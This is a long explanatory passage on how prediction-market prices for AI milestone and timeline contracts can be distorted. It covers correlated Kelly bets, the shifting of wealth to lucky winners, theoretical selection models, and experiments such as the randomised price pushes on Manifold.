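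Someone making several bets at once should stake slightly less on each if the bets are independent, and much less if they are correlated. A bettor with one even-money bet and a 55% chance of winning should stake 10% of her money. If she has ten such bets and they are independent, an approximation in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang, 2008) gives 9.2% on each. If the bets have a correlation of 0.2, a formula for correlated investments from Medo and colleagues gives about 3.5% on each. If she wrongly assumed independence, she would therefore stake 92% of her money instead of about 35%. She could then lose money over time even though every bet is favourable, whereas overestimating the correlation would cost her little. *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (2018) finds that two identical, perfectly correlated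 stocks should each get half the stake that one of them would get alone.

Careful traders would still struggle to find the exact stakes. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) explains that there is generally no simple formula for sizing simultaneous bets, and that a direct calculation has to consider every combination of wins and losses. The number of combinations doubles with each additional bet, so the practical limit is about 24 bets. The paper's method for handling hundreds of bets is fast because it assumes the bets are independent, which traders in AI markets can't assume.

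Some AI contracts are linked in the opposite direction. Only one company can top the LiveBench coding ranking on 31 December, so a bet on Anthropic and a bet on OpenAI partly hedge each other. *On Optimal Betting Strategies With Multiple Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2025) works out the best stakes in such cases, which are larger than separate Kelly bets would be. Other contracts overlap, as when one pays if a model passes 80% on a benchmark and another pays if it passes 90%. *Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly strategy for non-mutually exclusive bets* (Jacot and Mochkovitch, 2023) covers overlapping bets, which are common in horse racing. A typical portfolio of AI contracts may include all three kinds, and sizing each bet separately would make some stakes too large and others too small.

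In principle, the problem would disappear if Fast and Slow could trade a contract on every possible combination of results for the three milestones. Their money would then again move as Bayes' rule requires, whatever the correlation. *Optimal Betting Strategies for Simultaneous Games* shows that bets on combinations can replicate any set of separate bets, as long as the bookmaker takes the same proportion of every wager.

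Such contracts are expensive in practice. Kalshi sells parlays, which pay out only if several events all happen. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that Kalshi's parlays on different sports games cost more than the product of the individual prices, and that the gap grows with the number of games. Games between different teams are presumably close to independent, so most of this gap must be a markup. A trader who wanted to use a parlay to bet that AI milestones are linked would have to pay a similar markup. *ParlayMarket* (2026) proposes an automated trader that would price single contracts and parlays from the same joint probabilities and use the bets it receives to estimate how the events are linked.

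### Winnings from other kinds of question

Even a transfer of money that was fair on milestones can misprice timeline contracts. Suppose Fast thinks there is a 70% chance of general AI by some year in the 2030s, and Slow thinks there is a 20% chance. If they had equal amounts of money, a contract paying $1 if general AI arrives by that year would cost 45 cents. After three independent milestone successes, Fast has eight ninths of the money and the contract costs 64 cents. That price is right only if the better predictor of milestones is certain to also have the better view of the date.

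If that connection holds only 60% of the time, Fast's view deserves 58% of the weight and the price should be 49 cents. At 80%, her view deserves 73% and the price should be 57 cents. If skill on milestones doesn't predict skill on timelines, the price should still be 45 cents, and the whole rise is a distortion.

By the chain rule, a trader's wealth contains one factor for every question she has bet on. The mistake comes from counting all of these factors in full, as the market does. Someone deciding which trader to trust on timelines would count only the factors from closely related questions in full, shrink those from weakly related ones, and ignore the rest.

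Milestone results surely deserve some weight, since the Metaculus definition of general AI includes benchmark scores. But predicting next year's scores mostly requires a feel for current trends, while the date of general AI depends on whether those trends last and whether benchmark skills carry over to other kinds of task. Fast could be very good at predicting next year's scores and have no special insight into the other two questions.

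Wins on sports bets deserve almost no weight in a market on AI timelines, yet sport accounts for most of the trading on the exchanges. Suppose Fast and Slow have $1,000 each, and a trader who won $8,000 on football and happens to share Fast's view of timelines joins them. The timeline contract rises from 45 to 65 cents without any new information about AI.

One defence is that people who win on football may be good at judging odds in general, and they may well be more careful than the average bettor. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the relationship between prices and actual frequencies on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left before the result and the size of the trade. Political prices, for instance, are often too close to 50%. Someone who has learned to exploit the typical errors in football prices may therefore find different errors in AI prices.

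A better defence is that sensible traders bet less on subjects they know little about. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that when traders use fractional Kelly betting, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth times the Kelly fraction. If the football winner bets a tenth of the Kelly amount on AI while Fast and Slow bet the full amount, his $8,000 counts as $800, and the price is 52 cents instead of 65. They also suggest that traders could learn the right fraction by raising it when their own forecasts beat the market and lowering it when they don't. A trader who did this separately for each subject would start with small bets on AI and increase them only after his AI forecasts beat the market. On a timeline question, though, he might wait years for a first result to learn from.

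### How wrong the price can become

The damage on any single question is limited. After the three linked successes that both traders treated as separate, Slow has a ninth of the money, so the market's log loss on the next contract can exceed his by at most ln 9, or 2.20. If the money had moved correctly, he would have a third of it and the limit would be ln 3, or 1.10.

The market would reach 2.20 only if Fast were certain of something that then didn't happen. With her usual 80%, the figure is much smaller. If the next milestone fails, the market's log loss is 1.41 and Slow's is 0.51, a gap of 0.90. With the correct wealth shares, the gap would be 0.59, so overlooking the link adds 0.31. If the milestone succeeds, the extra weight on Fast's view makes the market's log loss 0.13 smaller than it would be with the correct shares. If the true chance is 40%, as Slow believes, the distortion adds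 an average of 0.14 per contract to the market's log loss.

Fast's own beliefs also limit the harm. As long as she says 80%, the price can't go above 80 cents however rich she gets, and the market's loss can't differ from Slow's by more than 1.10. A trader who is almost certain can do far more damage with the same amount of money.

Later results gradually undo the error, provided they are unconnected to the earlier ones. If Slow is right, the two traders will typically have equal money again after about five unconnected milestones, compared with about two if the money had moved correctly. But if all the milestones in a year depend on the same cause, each year provides only one such result, and recovery could take about five years. The price of a timeline contract on general AI in the 2030s could therefore be distorted for much of the time it trades.

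## Theory: models in which winners' beliefs count for too much

Prices can lean heavily towards recent winners' beliefs even if nobody mistakes correlated results for independent ones. Economists have described several ways this can happen, and some ways in which luck decides who ends up with the money. Most of their models assume a long series of similar bets among a closed group of traders. AI questions are few, correlated and mostly unrepeated, and new money can arrive at any time, so some of the results apply only loosely.

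### Prices that follow the winners

Martin and Papadimitriou (2022), in *Sentiment and Speculation in a Market with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, model investors who trade while good or bad news arrives step by step. Each investor has a fixed belief about the chance that the next piece of news will be good, and maximises expected log wealth, as Kelly bettors do. Those who turn out to be right "whether through luck or judgment" get rich, so prices reflect more optimism after good news and more pessimism after bad news, even though no investor's beliefs have changed.

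Suppose the investors start with equal wealth and their beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. After m pieces of good news out of t, the money-weighted average belief is (m + 1)/(t + 2). It starts at 50% and falls to 33% after one piece of good news and three of bad.

The paper's main example is a risky bond. It pays $100 after 50 days unless all 50 bring bad news, in which case it pays $30. The median investor thinks good and bad news are equally likely each day, so she puts the chance of default below 10⁻¹⁵. The bond nevertheless starts at $95.63, for two reasons:

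- The average probability of default across all investors is 1/51, or about 2%, because a few extreme pessimists think default is likely.
- The bond is everything these investors own. A default would make them all poorer, so they value money more in that event, and the price implies a default chance of 6.25%.

Only the first reason applies to a prediction market, where payouts redistribute a fixed amount of money, but it can have a large effect on timeline questions. Suppose a contract pays $1 only if ten AI milestones all arrive, one after another, and traders' estimates for each milestone are again spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The same mathematics gives a price of 1/11, or 9.1 cents, although the median trader thinks the contract has a 0.1% chance of paying out. After five successes the price is 54.5 cents, while the median trader gives the remaining five milestones a 3% chance of all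 arriving.

Some of the buyers don't expect the contract to pay out either. A trader who gives each milestone a 60% chance thinks the contract is worth 0.6 cents, yet she buys it at 9.1 cents because the price will double to 18.2 cents if the first milestone arrives, which she thinks is more likely than not. About 29% of the traders in this example start by buying a contract they consider overpriced. In the bond example, more than 40% of investors initially trade against their own view of what the bond is worth. A timeline price could therefore partly reflect guesses about the next few price swings rather than opinions about when general AI will arrive.

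### Why moderates resist the swing

A trader who always gives the next milestone a 50% chance thinks its contract should cost 50 cents. If traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the contract costs 75 cents after two successes, so she sells, and 25 cents after two failures, so she buys. Martin and Papadimitriou find that moderate investors behave like this in general, while extremists bet more aggressively as prices move in their favour.

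The moderates dampen the swings, but a long run of similar news drains their money. In the bond example, the median investor borrows to buy more each time the price falls, and she loses almost everything after about ten straight days of bad news. Someone who expects moderate AI progress could run out of money in the same way during several fast years, when her opinion would be most useful as a counterweight.

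In one version of the model, investors also revise their own beliefs using Bayes' rule. This makes the effect larger, because good news both shifts money to the optimists and makes everyone more optimistic. In the ten-milestone example, if traders are unsure of their own estimates and the median trader's estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the contract opens at 10.7 cents instead of 9.1. The price is higher because traders know that early successes would raise everyone's estimates for the later milestones.

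This second movement of the price isn't necessarily double counting. Martin and Papadimitriou prove that when beliefs are fixed, the market again behaves like a single Bayesian investor whose initial uncertainty matches the spread of beliefs. When traders also learn individually, it behaves like a Bayesian investor with wider initial uncertainty. That investor is unsure both which trader to trust and how good that trader's estimate is, and one success is evidence on both points. Double counting does occur if traders revise their estimates by more than their own uncertainty justifies, for instance because they copy a price that has already moved.

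The swings are therefore excessive only if the wrong people hold the money at the start. If people with extreme views hold much more of it than their arguments justify, the price starts with too much uncertainty and overreacts to every piece of news. Sincere views on AI range from general AI within a few years to none this century, so wide initial uncertainty may be reasonable.

This is the closest of the models discussed here to a timeline contract, because it needs no repeated bets and traders can profit before the final payout. But it assumes that nobody adds money and that everyone can trade freely at a single price, whereas AI markets often have wide gaps between buying and selling prices. Investors with fixed beliefs also treat each piece of news as independent of the last, so linked milestones would make them overreact as Fast and Slow did.

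### Smaller stakes and a shorter memory

Many traders use fractional Kelly betting, which gives the price a shorter memory. Suppose a trader with belief p stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount on a contract that costs m. Her stake is

λ(p − m)/(1 − m).

A trader who bets a fraction λ of the Kelly stake bets the same share of their money as a full Kelly bettor whose belief is p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m, a mixture of the trader's belief p and the price m, because p′ − m = λ(p − m). For example, a trader who puts the probability at 80% when the price is 50 cents, and who bets one fifth of Kelly, stakes 12% of their money. A full Kelly bettor who puts the probability at 56% stakes the same share.

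Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret the fraction as confidence. If a trader thinks her opinion rests on 10 observations and the market price on 40, then by Bayes' rule she should give her own opinion a weight of 10/50, or one fifth.

They also repeated their simulation with everyone betting one fifth of Kelly. The price no longer followed the event's overall frequency and kept swinging after that frequency had settled near 50%. It closely matched a discounted frequency, in which each round counts 0.96 times as much as the round after it. They chose 0.96 by hand because it fitted well. With that discount, all past rounds together count 25 times as much as the latest round, and a result loses half its influence after 17 rounds.

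The reason is that with full Kelly bets, the market's probability, which sets the payouts, cancels out of the ratio of two traders' wealth, so an old result counts as much as a new one. With fractional bets it doesn't cancel. Take a pessimist who gives each event a 20% chance when the price is 80 cents. With full Kelly bets, a success cuts his money to a quarter and a failure quadruples it, so one failure makes up for one success. At one fifth of Kelly, he loses 15% after a success and gains 60% after a failure, so one failure makes up for almost three successes. A trader who has been losing can therefore recover quickly, so the effect of early results fades.

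Discounting old results distorts the price if the true chance never changes. A price that followed the discounted frequency would typically be about 7 points away from 50 cents, however long the market ran. But discounting makes sense if the chance drifts, and the pace of AI progress probably does drift as methods and spending change.

The shorter memory is more of a problem when results are correlated. If ten milestone contracts settle each year, 25 rounds cover two and a half years. If contracts that settle in the same year have a correlation of 0.5, those 25 results provide only about as much evidence as 4.5 independent ones. The price could then follow the last two or three years of AI progress and give little weight to anything earlier.

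### When losers keep some of the money

Small stakes also let traders with poor forecasts stay in the market, which can make the price more accurate. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) simulates two traders who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 60%. One always believes the probability is 30%, and the other always believes it is 80%.

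With full Kelly bets, the 80% trader ends up with all the money because his log loss averages 0.778 per round, against 0.865 for his rival. The price goes to 80 cents, which is 20 points too high, and stays there because nobody else has money left to correct it. If a third trader who believes 50% joins, he has the lowest log loss of the three, so he takes all the money and the price ends at 50 cents, which is 10 points too low.

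When the first two traders bet only 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the price averaged about 60 cents. With bets this small, a trader makes money on average if she is on the right side of the price, even if her forecast is far off. Gu and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster's estimate is 90%, the market price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market, but she makes an average of 10 cents on each contract she buys. With full Kelly bets, she would stake 80% of her money each time, and in a typical run her wealth would shrink by about a quarter per bet.

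In the simulation, the 30% trader makes money by selling when the price is above 60 cents, and his growing wealth pulls the price down. When the price is below 60 cents, the 80% trader makes money by buying. On average, the 80% trader holds about 60% of the money, the share that makes the price right.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, repeated the experiment with a million runs and found a small but persistent gap between the average price and the truth, even with bets of 1% of Kelly. The gap disappears only as the bets shrink towards zero. Relative to the ordinary movement of the price, the gap was much larger at the more realistic fractions of a quarter and a half of Kelly. The price leans towards whichever trader has the lower log loss, so in the example it would average more than 60 cents.

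The average price can even be further from the true chance than one of the traders' beliefs. With a true chance of 20%, beliefs of 10% and 32%, and bets of 96% of Kelly, the average price was 31.9 cents, or 11.9 points off, while the 10% trader was 10 points off. Measured by expected log loss instead of distance, the average price is more accurate than both traders whenever both survive, as Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) emphasise in the published version of the paper.

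Bottazzi and Giachini also doubt that anyone bets 1% of Kelly. To bet so little out of risk aversion, a trader would need a risk-aversion coefficient between 75 and 120, compared with 1 for a full Kelly bettor. In a well-known laboratory experiment, at most 6% of participants had a coefficient above 1.37. But a trader may also put very little into each contract because she doubts her own forecasts or spreads her money over hundreds of contracts.

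In the 2016 paper, both traders survive if each one's wealth tends to grow relative to the other's when the other holds nearly all the money. If one trader believes the chance is 30%, the other believes it is 80%, and the true chance is 60%, this holds when both bet less than about 85% of the Kelly stake. Ordinary caution would therefore be enough to leave AI pessimists with some money after a run of fast years, though it wouldn't make the price right.

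### Traders who learn from the price

Fractional Kelly betting is the same as mixing one's belief with the price, so these models also show what happens when traders partly defer to the price. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, study traders who give a constant weight to the market's consensus and the rest to their own fixed view. If at least two traders with opposite biases give the consensus enough weight, it becomes more accurate than the best single trader, and it approaches the truth as they come to rely on it almost completely.

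Copying the price therefore helps traders only if they keep some of their own opinion. Bottazzi and Giachini studied a trader who adopts the last price as her belief. She does well if she has very little money. But if she is one of only two traders in the market, every new price falls between the last one and the other trader's belief, so the price moves steadily to that belief. This happens even if she knew the true probability at the start.

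*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also found, in a simulation, that distortions may fade slowly or oscillate when traders follow the price or are slow to update their beliefs. Many people who bet on AI read the same announcements and watch the same prices. If an optimist's winnings push up a timeline price and others take the new price as evidence, their beliefs can change and stay changed after the optimist has left.

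### When luck picks the winner

Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Betting, Selection, and Luck*, work out when chance alone decides which of two traders ends up with the money. They consider an event with a constant probability and two traders with fixed beliefs. Their test looks at what happens when one trader holds nearly all the money, so that the price is close to that trader's belief, and then at the reverse case. There are four possible results:

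- If the poorer trader tends to catch up in both cases, both survive.
- If the first trader tends to gain ground in both cases, she ends up with everything.
- If the second trader tends to gain ground in both cases, he ends up with everything.
- If the poorer trader tends to fall further behind in both cases, whoever gets far enough ahead stays ahead, and the order of the early results decides who that is.

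Except perhaps in borderline cases, chance can pick the winner in this way only when traders bet more than the Kelly amount. Suppose Fast, who gives each milestone an 80% chance, and Slow, who gives it 40%, are both half as averse to risk as a Kelly bettor. When Fast is rich and the price is near 80 cents, Slow stakes 87.5% of his money against the next milestone, where the Kelly amount would be 50%. If the milestone arrives, he is left with an eighth of his money. When Slow is rich and the price is near 40 cents, Fast stakes 93% of his money on the next milestone, where the Kelly amount would be 67%.

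Under the test in the 2019 paper, whether Fast or Slow wins depends on luck whenever the true rate of milestones is between about 42% and 76%. With Kelly bets, Fast would win in the long run if the rate were above 61%, and Slow would win if it were below. When bets are too large, the winner in that range therefore depends on who gets ahead early instead of who is more accurate.

Few traders would choose to bet like this, but they might do so by accident if they size linked AI contracts separately. For instance, half-Kelly stakes on four perfectly linked contracts add up to twice the Kelly amount. The mathematical result assumes independent events, so it doesn't directly cover the contracts within one year. It could apply roughly from year to year if each year's contracts count as one bet and different years are close to independent.

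*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) studies a market with a continuum of traders, so many that no individual matters. In this market, lucky traders with wrong beliefs can do better than skilled traders with accurate ones, yet prices are still efficient. One way to understand this is that, with enough traders, someone's belief will always happen to fit past results better than the true probability does. These lucky traders take much of the money, but none of them has enough to set the price alone. The result gives little reason to expect efficient prices in AI contracts that only a handful of people trade.

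### How long selection takes

The classical results on market selection are more favourable to skill. The economists Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Alvaro Sandroni proved versions of the claim that traders with less accurate beliefs eventually lose everything to those with more accurate ones. According to Dindo and Massari, Sandroni's theorem assumes that traders can buy a contract on every possible future event and plan their saving and spending over an unlimited horizon. It also assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits, everyone agrees on which events are possible, and all traders are equally patient. Under these assumptions, how much each trader dislikes risk doesn't affect who survives.

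The assumption about patience matters a lot for an exchange where people can withdraw their winnings. In the first Kets example, the logarithm of the 80% trader's wealth grows 0.087 faster per round than his rival's. If only he withdraws 10% of his balance after every round, that lowers the logarithm by 0.105 per round, so the less accurate 30% trader ends up with all the money. A calibrated model in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) gave similar results. When investors have identical preferences, those who are wrong do eventually disappear, but the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor with badly wrong beliefs can come to dominate the market.

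Selection can be slow even when everyone is equally patient. Martin and Papadimitriou calculate that if the true chance of good news is between 40% and 60%, an investor who believes it is 50% needs more than 34 rounds to lose half of her wealth share. Ten AI contracts a year with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent results a year, so traders who allow for the correlation would need roughly 19 years to get through 34 rounds. Over that period, the division of wealth among people with sensible but different views on AI would mostly reflect luck and starting wealth.

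Traders with similar information are particularly hard to tell apart by their winnings. When people bet against each other in a shared pool, the difference between their wealth growth rates equals the difference in how much information they have, according to *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). That difference may be very small for two well-informed people who follow the same AI laboratories.

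Betting small fractions of Kelly slows the process much further. In *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021), Vandin, Giachini and colleagues reran the Kets market with three traders who bet 1% of Kelly and believed the probability was 30%, 50% and 80%. Kets and colleagues had ignored the first 90,000 rounds to let the market settle, and concluded that all three traders could survive. Vandin and colleagues found that the market needed more than four million rounds to settle, and that at most two traders survive in the long run.

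| Trader's belief | Wealth share with the first 90,000 rounds ignored | Long-run wealth share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 51.9% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 39.2% | 33.2% |

The true chance was 60%, and both sets of shares imply an average price of almost exactly 60 cents. A price can therefore be accurate long before wealth has moved to the better forecasters. Its accuracy depends more on having traders with money on both sides of the true chance than on the best forecaster having won.

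### One-off questions and new money

Nearly all these models repeat the same bet with the same true probability, so a trader's bias stays the same and eventually costs him money. AI questions vary more, and someone may be too optimistic about coding benchmarks but too pessimistic about robots. Kets and colleagues suggest studying a market in which the chance of the event changes every round and each trader makes a fresh, slightly inaccurate estimate of it. They expect that only betting strategy would then determine who survives. If the people who bet on AI are about equally skilled, the richest may be those who sized their bets well or were lucky, and their opinions on timelines would deserve no extra weight.

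New money weakens all the wealth effects described so far. Suppose Fast and Slow start with equal money, each year provides one independent result, and Fast's predictions are right every year. At the end of each year, half of the money leaves the market and new traders bring in the same amount, split equally between those who share Fast's beliefs and those who share Slow's. After three years, Fast's side would hold 63% of the money, and a new milestone contract would cost 65.3 cents. In a closed market, her side would hold 89% and the contract would cost 75.6 cents. Even if Fast kept being right forever, her side would never start a year with more than about 64% of the money.

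The example assumes that the newcomers' opinions are balanced. If a fast year for AI mostly attracts people who expect more fast years, their deposits will push timeline prices in the same direction as the winners' profits.

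## Experiments: how far money moves a price, and for how long

In the models so far, the price moves as soon as money changes hands. In a real market, anyone who thinks the new price is too high can bet against it. So a wealth effect lasts only if other traders don't move the price back, either because they lack the money or because they take the new price as evidence. Researchers can test this by making trades that carry no information and watching how the price moves afterward.

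### Random pushes on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the first large test of this kind. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they selected 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose by 5 points, bought "no" in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. Prices also move on their own, so it takes hundreds of markets to measure the effect of a 5-point push.

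Right after the trades, the average prices in the two pushed groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The table shows how that gap changed.

| Time since the push | Gap remaining | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |
| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 points | 41% |

Other traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week and only another 6% over the next three weeks. The 60-day figure for open markets is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 to 8.1 points.

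These pushes cost very little, because the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move by 5 points. At the time, 200 units bought a $2 donation to charity. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny amount of money can move a small market for two months, but not how far a rich trader could move a large one.

Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of them. They moved each price by 4 points, spending $15.72 on average and never more than $175. The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so traders had undone 42% of the push. This reversal looks faster than in the play-money markets, but the difference may come from how busy the markets were. Among markets with any trading in the previous 24 hours, traders undid about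 43% of the push in the dollar markets and 51% in the play-money ones. The results give little sign that real money makes traders correct prices more reliably, though a sample of 110 markets is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

An earlier racetrack experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, which Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, gave a very different result. His random bets on horses seemed to have no effect after about 20 minutes. However, Camerer cancelled his bets before the race, while Rasooly and Rozzi let theirs stand. Racing bettors also see similar races every day and probably agree roughly on what each horse's odds should be, whereas people betting on AI timelines have no comparable record of past arrivals of general AI.

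### Why part of a push stays

Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market to find out how much of a price push should last. Eleven traders each have 100 units of money, and their beliefs are spaced evenly from 0 to 100%. They trade with an automated market maker, a program that always offers both sides of the bet and raises the price of whichever side people buy. An outsider spends about 105 units on 201 "yes" contracts, which raises the price from 50 to 55 cents, then stops trading. After the traders adjust their bets, the price settles near 53 cents, so only about 40% of the increase reverses.

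The outsider still owns the 201 contracts, so other participants must hold the other side. In the simpler case where all eleven traders give the event a 50% chance, the market maker holds the other side of about 40 contracts for every point the price stays above 50 cents, and Kelly bettors with 1,100 units between them want the other side of about 44. That is about 84 contracts per point, so 201 contracts keep the price about 2.4 points higher. The simulation gives the same figure for traders who agree.

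The lasting part of a price push is smaller when there is more money on the other side. When Rasooly and Rozzi raised the number of traders to 61, each with 100 units, 82% of the push disappeared.

Unlike this outsider, someone who has won a lot of money goes on betting. In the simple case, somebody would have to own about 420 contracts to hold the price at 55 cents. A Kelly bettor who gives the event a 70% chance would want that many if she had about 690 units, which is nearly 40% of all the traders' money. Her demand wouldn't fade after a week, because she would keep the contracts for as long as she kept her opinion. An experiment with a single random push therefore probably understates how long a wealth effect lasts.

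The simulated push also lasts longer if traders learn from the price. If each trader puts 40% of the weight in their new belief on the price, they undo 33% of the push. They undo 16% if the weight is 80%, and none if they adopt the price as their belief.

Mantovani and Filippin (2026), in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, found that people do learn from prices in this way. They gave participants private clues about which of two equally likely states was true, and equal amounts of money to trade a contract on the answer. Afterwards, participants' beliefs had moved towards the price they had seen instead of towards the truth, and those with the best clues had typically become less accurate. Participants also disagreed less than before, so fewer had a reason to bet against the price. This supports the earlier suggestion that an optimist's effect on beliefs can outlast her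 money.

### Which markets recovered

On Manifold, traders corrected some kinds of market more than others. The table shows how much of the 10-point gap remained after a week.

| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the last 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Metaculus had the same question | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| More traders than the median market | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
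| More total trading than the median market | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |

Only the first difference is significant at the 5% level. The second and third come close, and the last could easily be chance. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so a busy market may recover well for some other reason, such as having a clearer question. Still, the pattern fits the simulation, and even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the push had faded after a week.

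The Metaculus result is the most relevant to AI timeline markets. Nobody stakes money on Metaculus, so traders can compare a market price with a forecast that no one's winnings have moved. Wealth effects may therefore distort a timeline contract less if it has a well-known Metaculus counterpart. This benefit depends on the forecasters not basing their forecasts on the exchange price.

Artificial intelligence was the most common topic in the experiment, with 103 of the 817 markets, so the general result probably applies to short-term AI questions. But Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than ten traders and markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025, which ruled out any contract on general AI in the 2030s. They suspected such long-run markets would be easier to move.

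A second set of Manifold records shows that prices in thin markets can be wrong without anyone pushing them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. A typical market had only nine traders besides its creator. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. The error appeared within a day of opening, and much of the correction came late, from the creator, whose orders supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer. In markets about outside events, creators supplied 9%.

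The cause there was a lack of information rather than a shift of wealth, but in both cases the price recovers only if someone who knows better is willing to trade. On a milestone question, that might be an engineer who has seen a model's test scores, but nobody has seen the answer to a timeline question.

### One trader with a large share of the money

The Manifold experiment tested small pushes in different markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the 2026 simulation study mentioned earlier, varied one trader's share of the money. It simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one large trader whose estimate was always 10 points too high. The large trader's share ranged from small to very large, and the study ran each case 100 times. The price became noticeably wrong once the large trader had about 40% of the money, or about 67 times as much as the average other trader.

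They also derived a formula for the error:

price error = large trader's wealth share × large trader's own error.

The price is again the money-weighted average of traders' estimates, so a trader with 40% of the money and an estimate 10 points too high makes the price 4 points too high. The 40% threshold is specific to that example. A trader whose estimate is 40 points too high needs only 10% of the money to cause the same error, and people's estimates of when general AI will arrive differ by at least 40 points.

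The formula assumes that the other traders ignore the price. Suppose instead that they mix it with what they know, giving it a weight h. As with fractional Kelly betting, this has the same effect as cutting their money to a fraction 1 − h of what it was. If the large trader's share is ρ and her own error is Δ, the price error becomes

ρΔ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − h)).

The table applies this to a market where one large trader's estimate is 20 points too high and the other traders' estimates would be right on average if they ignored the price.

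| Large trader's wealth share | Others ignore the price | Others give it half the weight | Others give it 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 points | 3.6 points | 10.5 points |
| 30% | 6.0 points | 9.2 points | 16.2 points |
| 50% | 10.0 points | 13.3 points | 18.2 points |

A trader with a tenth of the money distorts the price more when the other traders mostly trust the price than a trader with half of the money does when the others form their own estimates. The laboratory result on learning from prices is therefore as important as any figure on wealth.

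How long an error lasts depends on the same habits. In the simulation, a large trader with 30% of the money pushed the price away from the truth, and moderate trust in the price among the other traders made little difference to how fast it recovered. The slow, oscillating recovery mentioned earlier appeared when the others relied entirely on the price. Traders who stick to their old estimates also slow recovery, but in the markets without a large trader, prices stayed close to the truth until traders gave those estimates more than about 80% of the weight.

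Those results depend on the generous assumption that each trader receives a new private signal in every round, centred on the true probability, so information about the right answer keeps entering the market. Election polls and benchmark scores work a little like that. Evidence about when general AI will arrive comes slowly and people disagree about what it means, so traders on that question are closer to the stubborn end of the model. The large trader also can't change her mind, which fits a committed optimist about AI better than a thoughtful one.

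### Laboratory markets with rich and poor traders

In the models, a rich trader's opinion is no better than anyone else's, but rich traders may be better informed because they have more reason to pay for research. If $100 of research would improve a trader's return by 5%, it is worth the cost for someone with $10,000 to bet but not for someone with $200. Siemroth included this effect in a theoretical model in 2014. In a numerical example, letting traders gather information reduced the average bias of the price by 10 percentage points.

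Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, tested the idea with traders who started with unequal amounts of money. Richer traders bought more information, and prices came closer to the true value when traders had more information. A price that gives rich traders more weight can therefore be a better forecast even if they became rich by luck. But the experimenters sold clues to the right answer. A trader who wins money on coding benchmarks can pay for faster news about the next benchmark, but it's much less clear what she could buy to learn when general AI will arrive.

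Robin Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators* (Overcoming Bias) that rich traders who want the price to be wrong make it more accurate, because informed traders come to win their money. He cites two of his own laboratory experiments in support. The agent-based study also found that well-informed traders earned more when a biased large trader was present. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* that single-minded manipulators with enough money could destroy a laboratory market's ability to pool what its traders knew. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) report that a well-funded trader also had some success in a real election market.

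Hanson's mechanism needs informed traders who can recognise the bias and afford to bet against it, but in markets on AI timelines they may be unable to do either. Traders who know a manipulator's motive can infer which way the price is wrong. A lucky optimist is sincere, though, and her record of wins makes her look like the informed trader. If the people who disagree with her have just lost their money on milestone contracts, they can't afford to bet against her.

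Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova (2014), in *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets*, looked at whether past winners make prices better. In each of seven sessions, six people traded an asset that paid either 0 or 20 cents every two minutes, ten times in all. Its expected value started at 100 cents and fell by 10 cents with each payment. After three such markets, the researchers split the six into pairs of top, middle and bottom earners and put each pair into a new market with four beginners.

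Prices were furthest from the true value in the markets with low earners and closest in the markets with middle earners. The markets with high earners fell in between, and their difference from the middle group could easily be chance. The researchers think this happened because very high and very low earners both tended to come from markets with large price bubbles and kept trading the same way. They also found that extreme earners traded more and held riskier positions.

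So the winners did not improve prices, though seven sessions may have been too few to detect a moderate benefit. The experiment also tested only part of a wealth effect, because everyone started each market with the same three units of the asset and 400 cents. The winners carried their behaviour into the next market but not their money. If they had kept the money, their habits would presumably have affected prices more.

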